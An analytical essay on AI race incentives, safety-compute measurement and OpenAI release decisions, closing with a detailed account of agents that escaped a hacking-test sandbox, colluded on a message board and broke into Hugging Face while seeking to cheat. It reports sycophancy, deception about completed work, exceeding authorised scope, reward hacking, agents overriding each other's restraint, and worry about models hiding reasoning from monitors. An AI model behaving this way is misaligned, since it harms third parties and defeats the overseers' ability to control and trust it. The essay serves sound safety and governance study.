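A company that takes extinction seriously may still have an incentive to underfund the research that could prevent it. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), a paper from Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, models this incentive mathematically.

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, n teams race to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a skill level c, which is equally likely to be anything from 0 to μ, and chooses a safety level s from 0 to 1. The team with the highest c − s wins, so each unit of safety cancels out a unit of skill. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. They call c "capability", but it describes how good a team is at building AI, not what the finished system can do.

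A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e. Enmity, e, ranges from 0, when the team doesn't care who succeeds, to 1, when it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that no team knows anyone's skill, including its own, and all of them choose the same s. One team considers lowering its safety by a tiny amount ε. That raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. Winning in place of a rival is worth s − s(1 − e), or se, so the expected gain is εse/μ. The price is that its AI is more dangerous by ε, which matters only if the team wins. With n equal teams that happens one time in n, so the expected cost is ε/n. The teams stop cutting safety when the gain equals the cost:

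s = μ/(en), with a maximum of 1.

If μ and the enmity e are both 1, a race between two teams leads each to choose a safety level of 0.5, and the risk of disaster is 50 percent. With five teams, each chooses 0.2, and the risk is 80 percent. Halving the enmity in the two-team race makes both teams choose complete safety. More teams mean less safety because each one is less likely to win, and a team that expects to lose has less reason to worry about how dangerous its own AI would be.

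In the formula for the probability of at least one fatal choice, each additional developer adds another chance of such a choice. In the race model, only the winner's choice matters, but every team takes more risk when it has more rivals. If both effects operate, adding developers increases the danger more than either calculation suggests.

Teams also take more precautions when their skills differ more. With μ = 2, five bitter rivals choose a safety level of 0.4 instead of 0.2, because luck and talent separate them more widely and a small cut in safety is less likely to change who wins. Near μ = 0 the teams are almost equally skilled, so cutting safety decides the race and nobody takes any precautions. Enmity and the number of teams are social variables, and Armstrong and colleagues suggest reducing both by building trust and merging projects. They think the technology largely determines μ,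 though funders could favour kinds of research in which taking risks brings little advantage. Calculating the risk requires knowing both how hostile the developers are and how widely their skills differ.

### When teams know where they stand

The assumption that teams know nothing about their own skill is a strong one, and the encouraging result for two moderately hostile teams depends on it. Armstrong and colleagues also solved the model for teams that know only their own skill and for teams that know everyone's. With μ = 1, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

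| Teams | Enmity | No team knows any skill | Each knows its own | All know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

A team that knows only its own skill x chooses a safety level s = x/(en − e + 1), capped at 1, so the weakest teams take the biggest risks. When everyone's skill is public, the leader always wins, and it chooses s = Δ/e, also capped at 1, where Δ is its lead over the second-place team. The leader can therefore be careful when it is far ahead, but it cuts safety sharply when a rival is close behind.

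Today's developers know a lot about one another, so the two right-hand columns are probably closer to their situation. Some are deliberately sharing more. In December 2026, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) published Anthropic's record of pretraining loss, a measure of how well its models compress text before the later stages of training. This was a response to OpenAI, which had published its own record the month before. In the race model, information like this can make a close race more dangerous. But Armstrong and colleagues point out that secrecy makes trust harder, and that coordination could let teams agree to be safer than they would be in a pure race.

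### What the race model leaves out

*Racing to the Precipice* mentions several possible refinements to its model, such as uncertain information and different levels of enmity between teams. The model also leaves out liability, regulation and shared safety research, and small changes to the equations show that each could matter a lot.

In the original model, a disaster is worth 0 to everyone, including the team that caused it. If liability made that team's loss as large as its gain from a success would have been, the disaster would be worth −1 to it, and five bitter rivals with μ = 1 would choose a safety level of 0.7 instead of 0.2. This is an argument for holding companies liable for serious accidents, but nobody could collect damages after human extinction.

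If a rule forced all teams to raise safety together, none would fall behind in the race. If five rivals all raised their safety level from 0.2 to 1, each would still have a one-in-five chance of winning, and the winner would no longer cause a disaster. Every team would be better off, as long as none could cheat. For the same reason, companies might accept a common slowdown that none would choose alone.

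Shared safety research would reduce how much precautions lower a team's score. If a full unit of safety took only half a unit off the score, instead of a whole unit, the equilibrium level of safety would double, up to the maximum of 1. In 2023, OpenAI promised to fund this kind of research. It planned to share the results widely and called the safety of other companies' models an important part of its work. But a company that does such research gives up compute, while its rivals get the results without giving up any. Each developer therefore has a reason to leave the research to others, even if it doesn't want to cut its own precautions.

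The reported refusals at OpenAI fit this incentive, but they don't prove it caused them. Sutskever's loss of influence would have had a similar effect, as would a sincere belief that testing current models was more useful than research on much later ones. The race model treats each team as a single decision-maker, but at OpenAI different people wanted the compute and allocated it, and the outcome depended partly on who had influence.

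The model also assumes that the first AI will be powerful enough for a failure to be a disaster. It therefore can't help anyone decide how likely such a system is, or whether people could stop one after a mistake.

### Safety work at Anthropic in 2026

More recently, Anthropic published an estimate that safety work used about 6 percent of its research and development compute from 13 to 20 July 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July*. AI-led research and development used about 12 percent.

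OpenAI's 20 percent was a share of all the compute it had secured by a certain date, while Anthropic's 6 percent is a share of its research compute alone, so the two figures don't show that Anthropic gives safety less than a third of what OpenAI promised. If research used half of all Anthropic's compute, the same work would be 3 percent of the total. The amount of compute given to safety also depends on how much a company uses overall. A company that cut safety's share from 20 to 6 percent while using ten times as much compute would be giving safety three times as much as before. The one week measured may also have been unusual, for instance if a large training run was in progress.

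The figure is still useful because it is specific and the company can repeat the measurement. Wheatley (2026), in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*, quotes Anthropic as saying that it tracks compute because outsiders can verify it more easily than most other inputs to AI research. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* adds that the numbers would probably shift if developers agreed to slow down together.

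Anthropic's October 2026 filing to sell shares to the public clearly shows the pressure to compete. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) says the company expects to lose to its rivals if it doesn't achieve recursive self-improvement. He also thinks the filing plays down Anthropic's willingness to bear real costs for safety. A prospectus is written for investors, so it may understate what the company would do for other reasons. But a developer that believes it must win or fail is close to the high-enmity case in the race model. By Mowshowitz's count, Anthropic had also committed roughly $800 billion to compute, so even a small percentage of that for safety could be a very large sum.

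Headcount is also a poor measure of capacity for safety research. The Superalignment team had about 25 people when it ended, but how much they could do depended heavily on their access to chips. Headcount will become an even worse measure as AI systems take over more of the research, because a few people with a lot of compute may then achieve more than a large department without it.

### Better ways to measure safety

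In the race model, s is the probability that the winner's AI works safely. A company devotes a share of its computing budget to safety in the hope of raising s, but nobody knows how much a given amount will raise it. A wasteful team can use more compute than an efficient one and discover less. The share needed also depends on what the AI can do, since a share that was adequate for a chatbot may be far too small for an agent that can break into computer networks.

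Some training is also hard to classify. Reinforcement learning can teach a model both to write better code and to be honest, as Kaplan notes, so a company could reasonably count some of the same training as either capability work or safety work. If a high safety share brings praise or legal advantages, the company has a motive to count it as safety work.

Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, propose defining capability work rather than safety work. They list the activities that make AI more capable and include doubtful cases, because mistaking capability work for safety work is the more dangerous error. A company would then gain less by relabelling a project as safety work, but some real safety research would count against the company.

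*Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) proposes that companies regularly report how much compute goes to AI research, safety research and serving customers, and that third parties verify the reports. A company would log the hours, chip type and purpose of every job on its chips, adjust for differences between chips, and add up the compute in each category.

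In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) give the example of an invented company that spends 64 percent of its compute on making models more capable, 4 percent on other research, which includes safety, and another 4 percent on classifiers that guard against misuse. On the proposal's website, Dean and Larsen (2026) warn that basic record-keeping would not hold up against a company determined to cheat, but they think stronger audits could limit the error to about 6 percent. If that means six percentage points of total compute, the error is larger than the invented company's allocation for other research. Such an audit could show that capability research had fallen from 64 to 20 percent, but it couldn't reliably show that safety research had doubled from 4 to 8 percent.

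Measuring results avoids some of these problems. Anthropic has begun to track how well people can oversee what its AI agents do and step in when necessary. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed that developers adopt limits based partly on pretraining loss, and cross each one only when they can understand and monitor their models well enough. Under a rule like that, a company would have to spend whatever the next milestone required, and could no longer use a fixed percentage as an excuse for stopping early. But someone has to define the milestones, and companies in a race would prefer easy ones. Kaplan sees drawbacks in using pretraining loss as a limit, and the measure doesn't capture what a model learns in reinforcement learning.

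Independent evaluators working inside a company could also watch how it treats its safety staff. Anthropic plans to bring in such evaluators from several organisations and give them about the same access as its own risk assessment teams. At OpenAI, evaluators with similar access, including to compute requests and budgets, could have reported the refusals while the Superalignment team still existed.

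## Two release decisions at OpenAI: GPT-4o and GPT-6.1 Astra

Safety researchers can warn a company about a model, but someone else usually decides whether to release it. OpenAI has publicly explained two of these release decisions. In April 2025 it released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, although some of its testers had doubts. In September 2026 it cancelled the release of a newer model, GPT-6.1 Astra, after researchers raised safety concerns.

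### How GPT-4o learned to flatter

The April 2025 update made GPT-4o sycophantic, meaning it told users what they wanted to hear. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) traces the problem to reinforcement learning. OpenAI scores each response with several reward signals, which measure qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the response. The update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, and included changes involving memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, as Uber's separate decisions about braking had. OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

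The updated model generally did well on automated tests of its behaviour. OpenAI then tried it on a small number of users, who seemed to like it. But OpenAI's standard measures of users' reactions include the same kind of thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that it had just used in training. A model trained to win approval would probably get good ratings whether or not its answers were good for people, so the user trial was weak evidence of quality.

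OpenAI also has experienced staff talk to each new model, in what it calls "vibe checks". Some said this one "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy. Staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for a while, but none of the tests before launch measured it.

OpenAI therefore had to weigh favourable numbers against a vague unease. Suppose, with invented figures, that one update in ten has a serious flaw, that testers feel uneasy about 80 percent of flawed updates and 30 percent of sound ones, and that users like both kinds equally. Users' approval then doesn't help the company identify flawed updates, but the chance of a serious flaw rises from 10 to about 23 percent when testers feel uneasy. A company could defend taking that risk if it could undo the harm within days, but not if the harm would be permanent.

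OpenAI launched the GPT-4o update because users had liked it, and later called that decision "the wrong call". The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, early usage and feedback had convinced staff that something was wrong. They changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours.

The harm was minor for most people, and OpenAI could easily remove its cause by restoring the old model. But that wouldn't undo what someone had already done on the newer model's bad advice. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reports that 500 million people use ChatGPT each week, so even a rare bad reply could reach many of them. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* relays a case from Bloomberg in which a user pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for affirmations, and ChatGPT supplied lines celebrating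 hunger.

### Stricter rules for a launch

In April 2025, the OpenAI safety tests that could block a launch mostly covered direct harm by malicious users. OpenAI also tested for deception and false statements, but mainly to track its progress. After the rollback, it began adding sycophancy tests to its launch process and said that deception, unreliability and personality problems would now be reasons to block a launch. It also promised to act on testers' doubts even when user tests looked good.

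By September 2026, OpenAI had stricter rules for using models inside the company as well. Its safety overview for GPT-6 Astra, the predecessor of GPT-6.1 Astra, described an alignment evaluation that could block a model before employees used it. OpenAI had also begun monitoring everything such models did, including their written reasoning.

### What stopped GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI had planned to put GPT-6.1 Astra into ChatGPT and its coding tool, Codex, in October, but it dropped the release. *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026) broke the news in The Wall Street Journal on 28 September. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told Zeff that the model was worse than its predecessor in two areas. It was more deceptive, because it wasn't always honest about what it had or hadn't done. It also did worse on what OpenAI calls "scope authorization", because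 it would push ahead with a task without asking permission and sometimes used outside tools and services even when that might be unsafe.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes tests of whether GPT-6.1 Astra's predecessor deceived users in coding tasks or when its search tool was broken, and whether it respected warnings and an automatic reviewer of its actions. OpenAI probably ran similar tests on GPT-6.1 Astra, since Jain compared the two models. Other outlets add little independent evidence. CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026), for example, relays the Journal's report, so the public account of what went wrong depends heavily on Jain.

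GPT-6.1 Astra was also better than earlier models at finishing difficult tasks without help. The Associated Press story *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) reports that the model had become more persistent, and that OpenAI needed to balance this against unauthorized behaviour. Persistence helps an agent complete a long task, but it can also take the agent past a limit its user wanted it to respect. Yudkowsky and Soares expect training on long tasks to have this effect. GPT-6.1 Astra looks like a mild example, though the two changes could have had separate causes.

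A mistaken release is also more harmful when the model is more capable. GPT-4o did harm through what it told people, which they could ignore, but an agent that exceeds its instructions can do damage without persuading anyone.

### Who decides

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group is made up of senior staff who recommend safeguards. According to OpenAI, the group reviews separate reports on a model's abilities and safeguards, estimates the remaining risk and advises on whether the model is safe enough to deploy. The company's leadership makes the decision, under the oversight of a board committee. Everyone with a formal role in this process either works for OpenAI or sits on its board.

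The process is meant for dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. It didn't cover flattery, and OpenAI admitted that it had reviewed its models' general behaviour less formally. In its account of the GPT-4o launch, OpenAI wrote that "we" decided, without naming anyone. Jain explained the decision on GPT-6.1 Astra, but her explanation doesn't show that she made it or that the advisory group recommended it.

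Capability thresholds don't seem to explain why OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra. IANS's *OpenAI shelves new model after safety tests* (2026) reports that OpenAI had already released GPT-6 Astra that month, after finding that it reached the company's highest threshold for cybersecurity. GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, has the same cybersecurity rating, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026). GPT-6.1 Astra came between these two models, so its dangerous abilities alone are unlikely to have stopped OpenAI from releasing it.

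### What the delay cost

After cancelling the release, OpenAI planned to focus on making its next models safer. It released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, according to Rojas (2026) in *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models*. OpenAI said the model scored 5.2 points above GPT-6 Astra on a test of multi-step professional work, at less than a third of the cost. The cancelled release had been planned for October, so customers waited between two and a half and seven weeks longer than planned for an improved Astra, depending on the intended day.

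OpenAI probably lost some revenue, but perhaps not much. Siddiqui (2026) reports in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that earlier in September OpenAI had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan because heavy use of Astra was straining its computing capacity. A better model could have attracted customers OpenAI didn't have the capacity to serve.

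OpenAI's other safety measures that summer added computing overhead and delayed training. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, puts the computing overhead of the company's new monitoring at about 20 percent. OpenAI also paused some frontier training for two weeks after that breach and held back a larger training run until 28 August. Rivals did not have to wait, and Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) contrasts the August pause with Anthropic's insistence that it had no need to slow down, while both companies were preparing to go public. The overhead and delays came from watching models more closely and pausing training, so they are weak evidence of how much a company loses by cancelling one release.

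### Why the outcomes differed

Four explanations are plausible: stricter rules, clearer test results, public pressure, and a replacement close at hand.

| | GPT-4o update, April 2025 | GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Rules | Deception tests mainly tracked progress | Deception could block a launch |
| Test results | Generally good, with vague doubts from testers | Worse than the predecessor in two areas |
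| Public pressure | None over this update, which OpenAI had not announced in advance | Strong after the summer's incidents |
| Alternative | Previous version of GPT-4o | GPT-6 Astra, with more capable models to follow |

Pressure can't fully explain the cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra. By 11 September, Siddiqui was describing viral warnings from former researchers, resignations, and a staff meeting at which chief executive Sam Altman discussed a joint pause with rivals. Yet OpenAI released two more models, GPT-6 Sol and Luna, later that month. Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, places their launch only a week before the cancellation. Pressure may still have made the company less tolerant of bad results.

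OpenAI also had a reason to talk about the decision. The news came a day before its annual developer conference, as AFP's *OpenAI Cancels New Model Release Over Safety Concerns* (2026) notes, and a day before a White House meeting with AI executives. A company may abandon other models without telling anyone, so outsiders can't tell from this case how often OpenAI refuses to release a model, or whether it has become more willing to do so.

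The replacement alone explains little, because OpenAI had a good alternative both times. In April 2025 it could have kept the existing version of GPT-4o, and waiting would have had little downside, as in 2026. OpenAI still launched the new version, then went back to the old one within days. The prospect of a stronger model soon may have made the 2026 decision easier, but the evidence doesn't show how much.

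The remaining explanations are the rules and the test results, which are hard to separate because rules determine which tests a company runs and what happens when a model fails one. Under the rules of April 2025, a poor deception score would not automatically have blocked GPT-6.1 Astra. But executives could have held it back anyway, and two clear regressions are much easier to act on than a feeling that something is off. Separating the two explanations would require a decision about a model with bad scores under the old rules, or about one with good scores but uneasy testers under the new rules. OpenAI describes no such decision in either account.

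A model that scores well but makes testers uneasy is also the most important case for extinction risk. OpenAI's tests could detect GPT-6.1 Astra's dishonesty, but a model that recognised the tests might get excellent scores. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) also discusses this problem. The only warning might then come from a few experienced people who felt that something was wrong, which is the warning OpenAI had in April 2025. In that case, OpenAI's promise to take such doubts seriously would matter far more than its ability to act on a failed test. The cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra did not show whether OpenAI would keep that promise.

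The release of GPT-6.2 Astra is similarly hard to interpret. OpenAI may have corrected the faults in GPT-6.1 Astra, or it may have accepted some of them.

### Stopping a release and stopping a model

The day after GPT-6.2 Astra came out, OpenAI published *Managing frontier AI risk*, a statement of how it protects against dangerous models from training onwards. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a detailed summary in a Japanese newspaper, describes three stages: research, internal deployment and external deployment. A model must pass a safety review before it moves to the next stage. The advisory group may examine decisions at any stage, and the board committee oversees them.

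During research, OpenAI relies mainly on isolation and monitoring, because it doesn't think it can yet count on alignment alone to prevent harm. It trains frontier models without an internet connection. In internal deployment, a model can reach the internet and the company's Slack messages, source code and infrastructure. OpenAI regards this access as a large increase in risk and, before allowing it, tests the model's alignment and how easily people can monitor it. External deployment adds tests, including some by outside evaluators for the most capable models.

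Cancelling a public release prevents only the last of these stages, so keeping GPT-6.1 Astra out of ChatGPT did not by itself stop employees from running it. The summer's security failure mainly involved a research model that OpenAI had no plans to release. Jain seemed to recognise the danger of internal use. In *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, Ray (2026) quotes her as wanting development to be safe whether a model is "in the company, or when we ship it to users".

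On 20 September, eight days before the cancellation, an agent in a training exercise exploited a badly configured part of OpenAI's network to send questions to an outside chatbot. 日本時事新聞 reports that the monitoring system detected this within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but staff took two and a half hours to stop the job. OpenAI then suspended training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October and added two independent barriers.

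OpenAI now has a central control that can cut off a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order. It would have saved very little time if staff spent most of those two and a half hours deciding what to do before giving the order.

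## The Hugging Face incident of July 2026

Between 8 and 13 July 2026, AI agents taking a routine hacking test inside OpenAI escaped their isolated environment, worked together without permission and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They were looking for ways to cheat on the test. The model they ran on was never meant for public release.

Two accounts of the incident came out on 26 August. OpenAI published a technical report, which it summarised in a blog post, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), by three outside researchers, examined what the agents did and why. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work for METR, and Ryan Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how to keep untrustworthy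 AI under control.

OpenAI meant the agents to work separately, but about 1,200 of them found one another on an improvised message board, where they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 took part in the attack. About 95 percent of the agents involved ran on the unreleased research model, and about 5 percent ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI's customers could already use. By OpenAI's count, the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and copied four private code repositories.

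### How OpenAI set up the test

The test, ExploitGym, measures whether a model can find and exploit weaknesses in software. Each agent worked in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer. OpenAI wanted to measure the most its models could do, so it switched off safeguards that are in the versions its customers use. These include filters that block dangerous hacking requests, standing instructions to stay within bounds, and a second model that reviews risky actions.

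Some of this was unavoidable, since a filter that blocks hacking would also block the test. But a monitor that only reads and raises the alarm would not affect the scores. OpenAI already had software that read its models' chain of thought (the reasoning a model writes out as it works) and flagged signs of misbehaviour. It covered many of the company's main training runs and most of its employees' use of coding agents, but not these tests.

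The sandboxes had no direct connection to the internet, but agents could install software through an internal service that was connected. Many sandboxes used the same login for this service. OpenAI says it balanced security against usefulness based on its understanding of the threat at the time. The isolation depended heavily on agents not finding a flaw in the internal service, even though OpenAI was testing their ability to find flaws.

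OpenAI also chose the tasks. None of its models had ever solved 198 of the 898, and ExploitGym's creators had said that some were probably impossible. Those 198 made up 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as one that a model had solved. Some agents could work for days, with far more computing effort than OpenAI's products allow, and those that used more were more likely to join the board. OpenAI could have removed the hopeless tasks or lowered the maximum effort.

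OpenAI had trained the research model to be persistent and to collaborate with other agents. The company later found that the model had sometimes been rewarded for cheating, and that it had cheated and probed its surroundings more often as training went on. OpenAI didn't intend to build a model that would break into another company, but it rewarded finished tasks without checking closely enough how the model had finished them.

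If OpenAI had placed the model at its "Critical" level, a stricter rule would have required safeguards during development. Tyler Johnston, founder of the watchdog group the Midas Project, thought a plain reading of the definition put the models at that level, according to Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has already blown past its own internal red lines* (2026). OpenAI did not answer Fortune's questions about this. The rule is also somewhat circular, because companies use tests like ExploitGym to help decide which level a model has reached. A company that waits for the result before choosing its safeguards will run the test without them. It can avoid this by containing every new model as if it had already reached the highest level.

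### Warnings before the break-in

OpenAI missed some warning signs and failed to act on others, as Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported. OpenAI's own accounts give this sequence:

| Date | What OpenAI staff saw | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An agent using a message board, and some forbidden internet access | Did not get the information to the leaders who later needed it |
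| 27 June | An automatic alert, which they traced to a hacking test and its message board | Advised that the test could continue |
| 5 July | An outage of the software service, and signs that agents had taken control of it | Took the service offline, rebuilt it and closed the known holes |
| 7 July | The rebuilt service in operation | Resumed hacking tests |

Late May was the best moment to act, because OpenAI was still training its new research models. Agents had been leaving messages since 12 May, and by 26 May some had reached the internet. The agents that rebuilt the message board in July ran on a model that OpenAI had trained while the first board was open. If staff had stopped the training in May and investigated, the resulting model might not have had the habit of leaving messages. Stopping a test in late June would have prevented some damage but would not have changed the model.

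The staff on call on 27 June knew that agents were using a message board and misusing the network, but still advised against stopping the run. Agents had gained administrator control of the software service on 26 June, but staff found evidence of this only after the service failed on 4 July.

After the outage, security staff removed the shared login, blocked the flaw the agents had used and told the software's developer about it. But shortly after midnight on 8 July, agents were back on the internet by another route. The leaders in charge of the response had not realised that there was a message board or understood what it meant, so they repaired the service and restarted the tests. Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *OpenAI Offers Straight Laced Postmortem* (2026) that someone who knew about the board would have had reason to ask how so many separate agents had learned the same trick.

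This looks like structural secrecy, one of the four mechanisms of drift that Barkett and colleagues find at AI companies, because different people held the information and the authority. NASA's engineers, too, had believed more than once that they had fixed the seals. But NASA's drift took years and OpenAI's took about six weeks, which is little time for people to get used to a problem. OpenAI's report also contains almost nothing about what its employees were thinking. They may have come to see it as normal for agents to probe their limits, or nobody may have taught them that such probing was a warning. Better instructions would fix the second problem but might not fix the first.

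### How OpenAI found out

Hugging Face noticed the break-in before OpenAI did. It shut the agents out on 13 July and announced a security incident on 16 July. The next day OpenAI, as a customer, asked Hugging Face whether the incident had affected OpenAI's data.

OpenAI discovered its part in the incident only because agents had also been attacking its internal systems, separately from the attack on Hugging Face, and set off an alert on 19 July. On 20 July, OpenAI staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of the credentials after the break-in. OpenAI told the public on 21 July.

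By the time of the alert, the agents had been out for eleven days. Mowshowitz thinks OpenAI might never have noticed if the agents had attacked only Hugging Face. That is possible, although Hugging Face had found the name of an OpenAI server in its own investigation and might have traced the attack to OpenAI.

Luck also seems to have limited the attack. Early on 12 July, a large share of the agents, including the main coordinators, stopped at about the same time. Wijk and colleagues could not establish why, but suspect an outside process killed the agents. Activity was already much lower when Hugging Face shut out the rest.

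OpenAI took several more days to remove the research model from use. It blocked ExploitGym on 20 July. By 23 July staff reported that they had shut down all work with that family of models, and on 25 July the company stopped all training and use of the model most responsible. On 29 July it found and shut down another version from the same family.

### The promised changes

OpenAI has since restricted its research systems' access to the internet, and it now puts high-risk code behind two independent layers of network isolation. It is building tools that use its own models to search for gaps. It requires chain-of-thought monitoring for all training and testing in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools. In training, OpenAI plans to reward agents for recognising a broken task and asking for help or stopping. It is also writing rules about which behaviour its staff must report,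 which teams must respond, and who can stop a run or approve its restart.

The most important change may be a 30-minute limit for checking the monitors' most severe alerts. If staff can't establish within that time that an alert is a false alarm, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. The test on 27 June continued because nobody saw enough reason to stop it, whereas under the new rule doubt is itself a reason to stop. Doubt was not treated as sufficient reason when Thiokol's engineers raised it the night before the Challenger launch.

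OpenAI's accident of 20 September was an early test of the new system. Detection took 15 minutes instead of eleven days, but stopping the job took two and a half hours, much longer than the 30-minute rule seems to allow.

### Three views of the lesson

OpenAI calls the incident a "warning shot" and accepts that it should never have happened. It attributes the agents' behaviour in the technical report to a "rare and unexpected confluence of events", namely impossible tasks, persistent models and messages from other agents. The failures in this account are serious, but each has a remedy, and OpenAI had already developed several of these remedies for its products.

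In *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, Cal Newport, a computer scientist who doubts that these companies can build superintelligence, criticizes the experiments more harshly, calling them reckless and negligent. He compares them to sending a fleet of experimental self-driving cars onto a motorway in the hope that one will last long enough to win a navigation contest. He thinks OpenAI was desperate for progress on a test it saw as a milestone toward superintelligence, and that its plans to sell shares may have added to the pressure.

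Negligence is a failure to take reasonable care, while recklessness usually means knowing about a risk and going ahead anyway. OpenAI's own account largely supports the charge of negligence. The charge of recklessness is harder to support, because the people who restarted the tests apparently didn't know what the agents had been doing. The comparison with cars is also unfair in one respect, because Uber chose to test on public roads, whereas OpenAI tried to keep its agents in a closed environment but contained them poorly.

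Newport also describes the agents as a common technology with dangerous features added and restrictions removed. That understates what was new. The agents found flaws that the software's makers hadn't known about, and hundreds of agents combined their discoveries. Most of the agents that software developers use every day would have achieved little even with the same restrictions removed.

Mowshowitz is as severe as Newport about the ignored warnings, which he considers the most alarming failure. He also notes that OpenAI admits in its blog post that early signals "should" have triggered an earlier response, but in its technical report only that they "could" have. However, he doesn't think better procedures would be enough. Any large training programme will contain some impossible tasks and some security gaps, and developers make models persistent on purpose, so he expects these conditions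 to combine again. He says an alignment plan has to work despite constant ordinary mistakes.

Mowshowitz worries most that the models were trying to cheat in the first place. If a developer corrects each kind of cheating as it turns up, models may learn to cheat only where nobody will notice. If it puts too much pressure on the chain of thought, they may learn to hide their reasoning. He approves of most of OpenAI's promised measures but still expects the approach to break down as models improve. Other researchers share part of this view. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that they think better security controls alone won't prevent similar incidents.

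Evidence could eventually show whether OpenAI or Mowshowitz is right. If correcting particular behaviours makes a model more trustworthy in general, OpenAI's later models should also behave better in situations their training didn't cover. The first sign was discouraging, since GPT-6.1 Astra was more deceptive than its predecessor and more willing to exceed its permissions. Although the training had not prevented this, OpenAI's procedures worked, because its tests caught the problem and the company withheld the model.

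### The same lapses with a weaker model

If the agents had been much less capable, the message board would probably have filled with failed attempts and OpenAI's mistakes would have had no victims. An early attempt to reach the internet through the software service failed on 8 May. GPT-5.6 Sol agents also did much less of the damage in July, and some of what they did relied on discoveries that other agents had shared.

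But a slightly weaker model might not have prevented the attack, because OpenAI ran so many agents (tens of thousands, according to Wijk and colleagues). Suppose, with invented figures, that 20,000 agents each have a 1 in 10,000 chance of finding a way out. The formula for at least one fatal choice gives an 86 percent chance that at least one agent succeeds, and it can then tell the others. If a weaker model makes each agent ten times less likely to succeed, the chance that at least one does is still 18 percent in one test and 63 percent over five. A modest reduction in capability would have given OpenAI more time, but it had not made good use of the six weeks of warnings it already had.

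What the agents could do together also depended on OpenAI's decisions, not just the model's ability. OpenAI decided how many agents to run and how long they could work, and it failed to keep them apart, which let them pool their results. Wijk and colleagues think the agents together reached milestones that no single agent of similar ability could have reached. A company can therefore make a group of agents less capable without changing the model.

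### The same model with monitoring in place

OpenAI says its current monitoring system would have caught the first relevant activity and alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face. Even a team that took two and a half hours to stop a job, as in September, would have had plenty of time.

OpenAI made this estimate after the fact and had used its knowledge of the incident to improve the monitoring tools for its investigation. A new kind of misbehaviour would be a harder test. But the agents wrote in their chains of thought that they were attacking a third party and that this was probably unauthorised, so even a much worse monitor would probably have noticed something.

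It is less certain that staff would have acted on the alert, since they had received one on 27 June and let the test go on. If a monitor catches 95 percent of such attacks and staff stop the run after half of the alerts, the attack still goes ahead about 52 percent of the time. If staff respond properly to 95 percent of the alerts, the figure falls to about 10 percent. A good monitor might therefore have achieved little if staff had responded as they did in June, and the new rule about pausing matters as much as the software.

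Standing instructions might also have helped. In a test OpenAI created after the incident, models were more than 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure when they ran with ChatGPT's usual instructions and supporting software. In the example with 20,000 agents, a hundredfold reduction would cut the chance of an escape from 86 to 2 percent. The real benefit could be smaller when agents give one another orders. In July, one agent stopped after reasoning that it should do no unauthorised harm, but resumed after another agent posted a go-ahead.

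Either a much weaker model or a monitor backed by an attentive team would therefore probably have prevented the attack. This supports the view that social processes can decide the outcome, at least at the capability level of OpenAI's models at the time. It is less reassuring about stronger models, because the July agents were easy to notice. They reasoned openly, crashed a service that staff depended on, and then attacked OpenAI itself.

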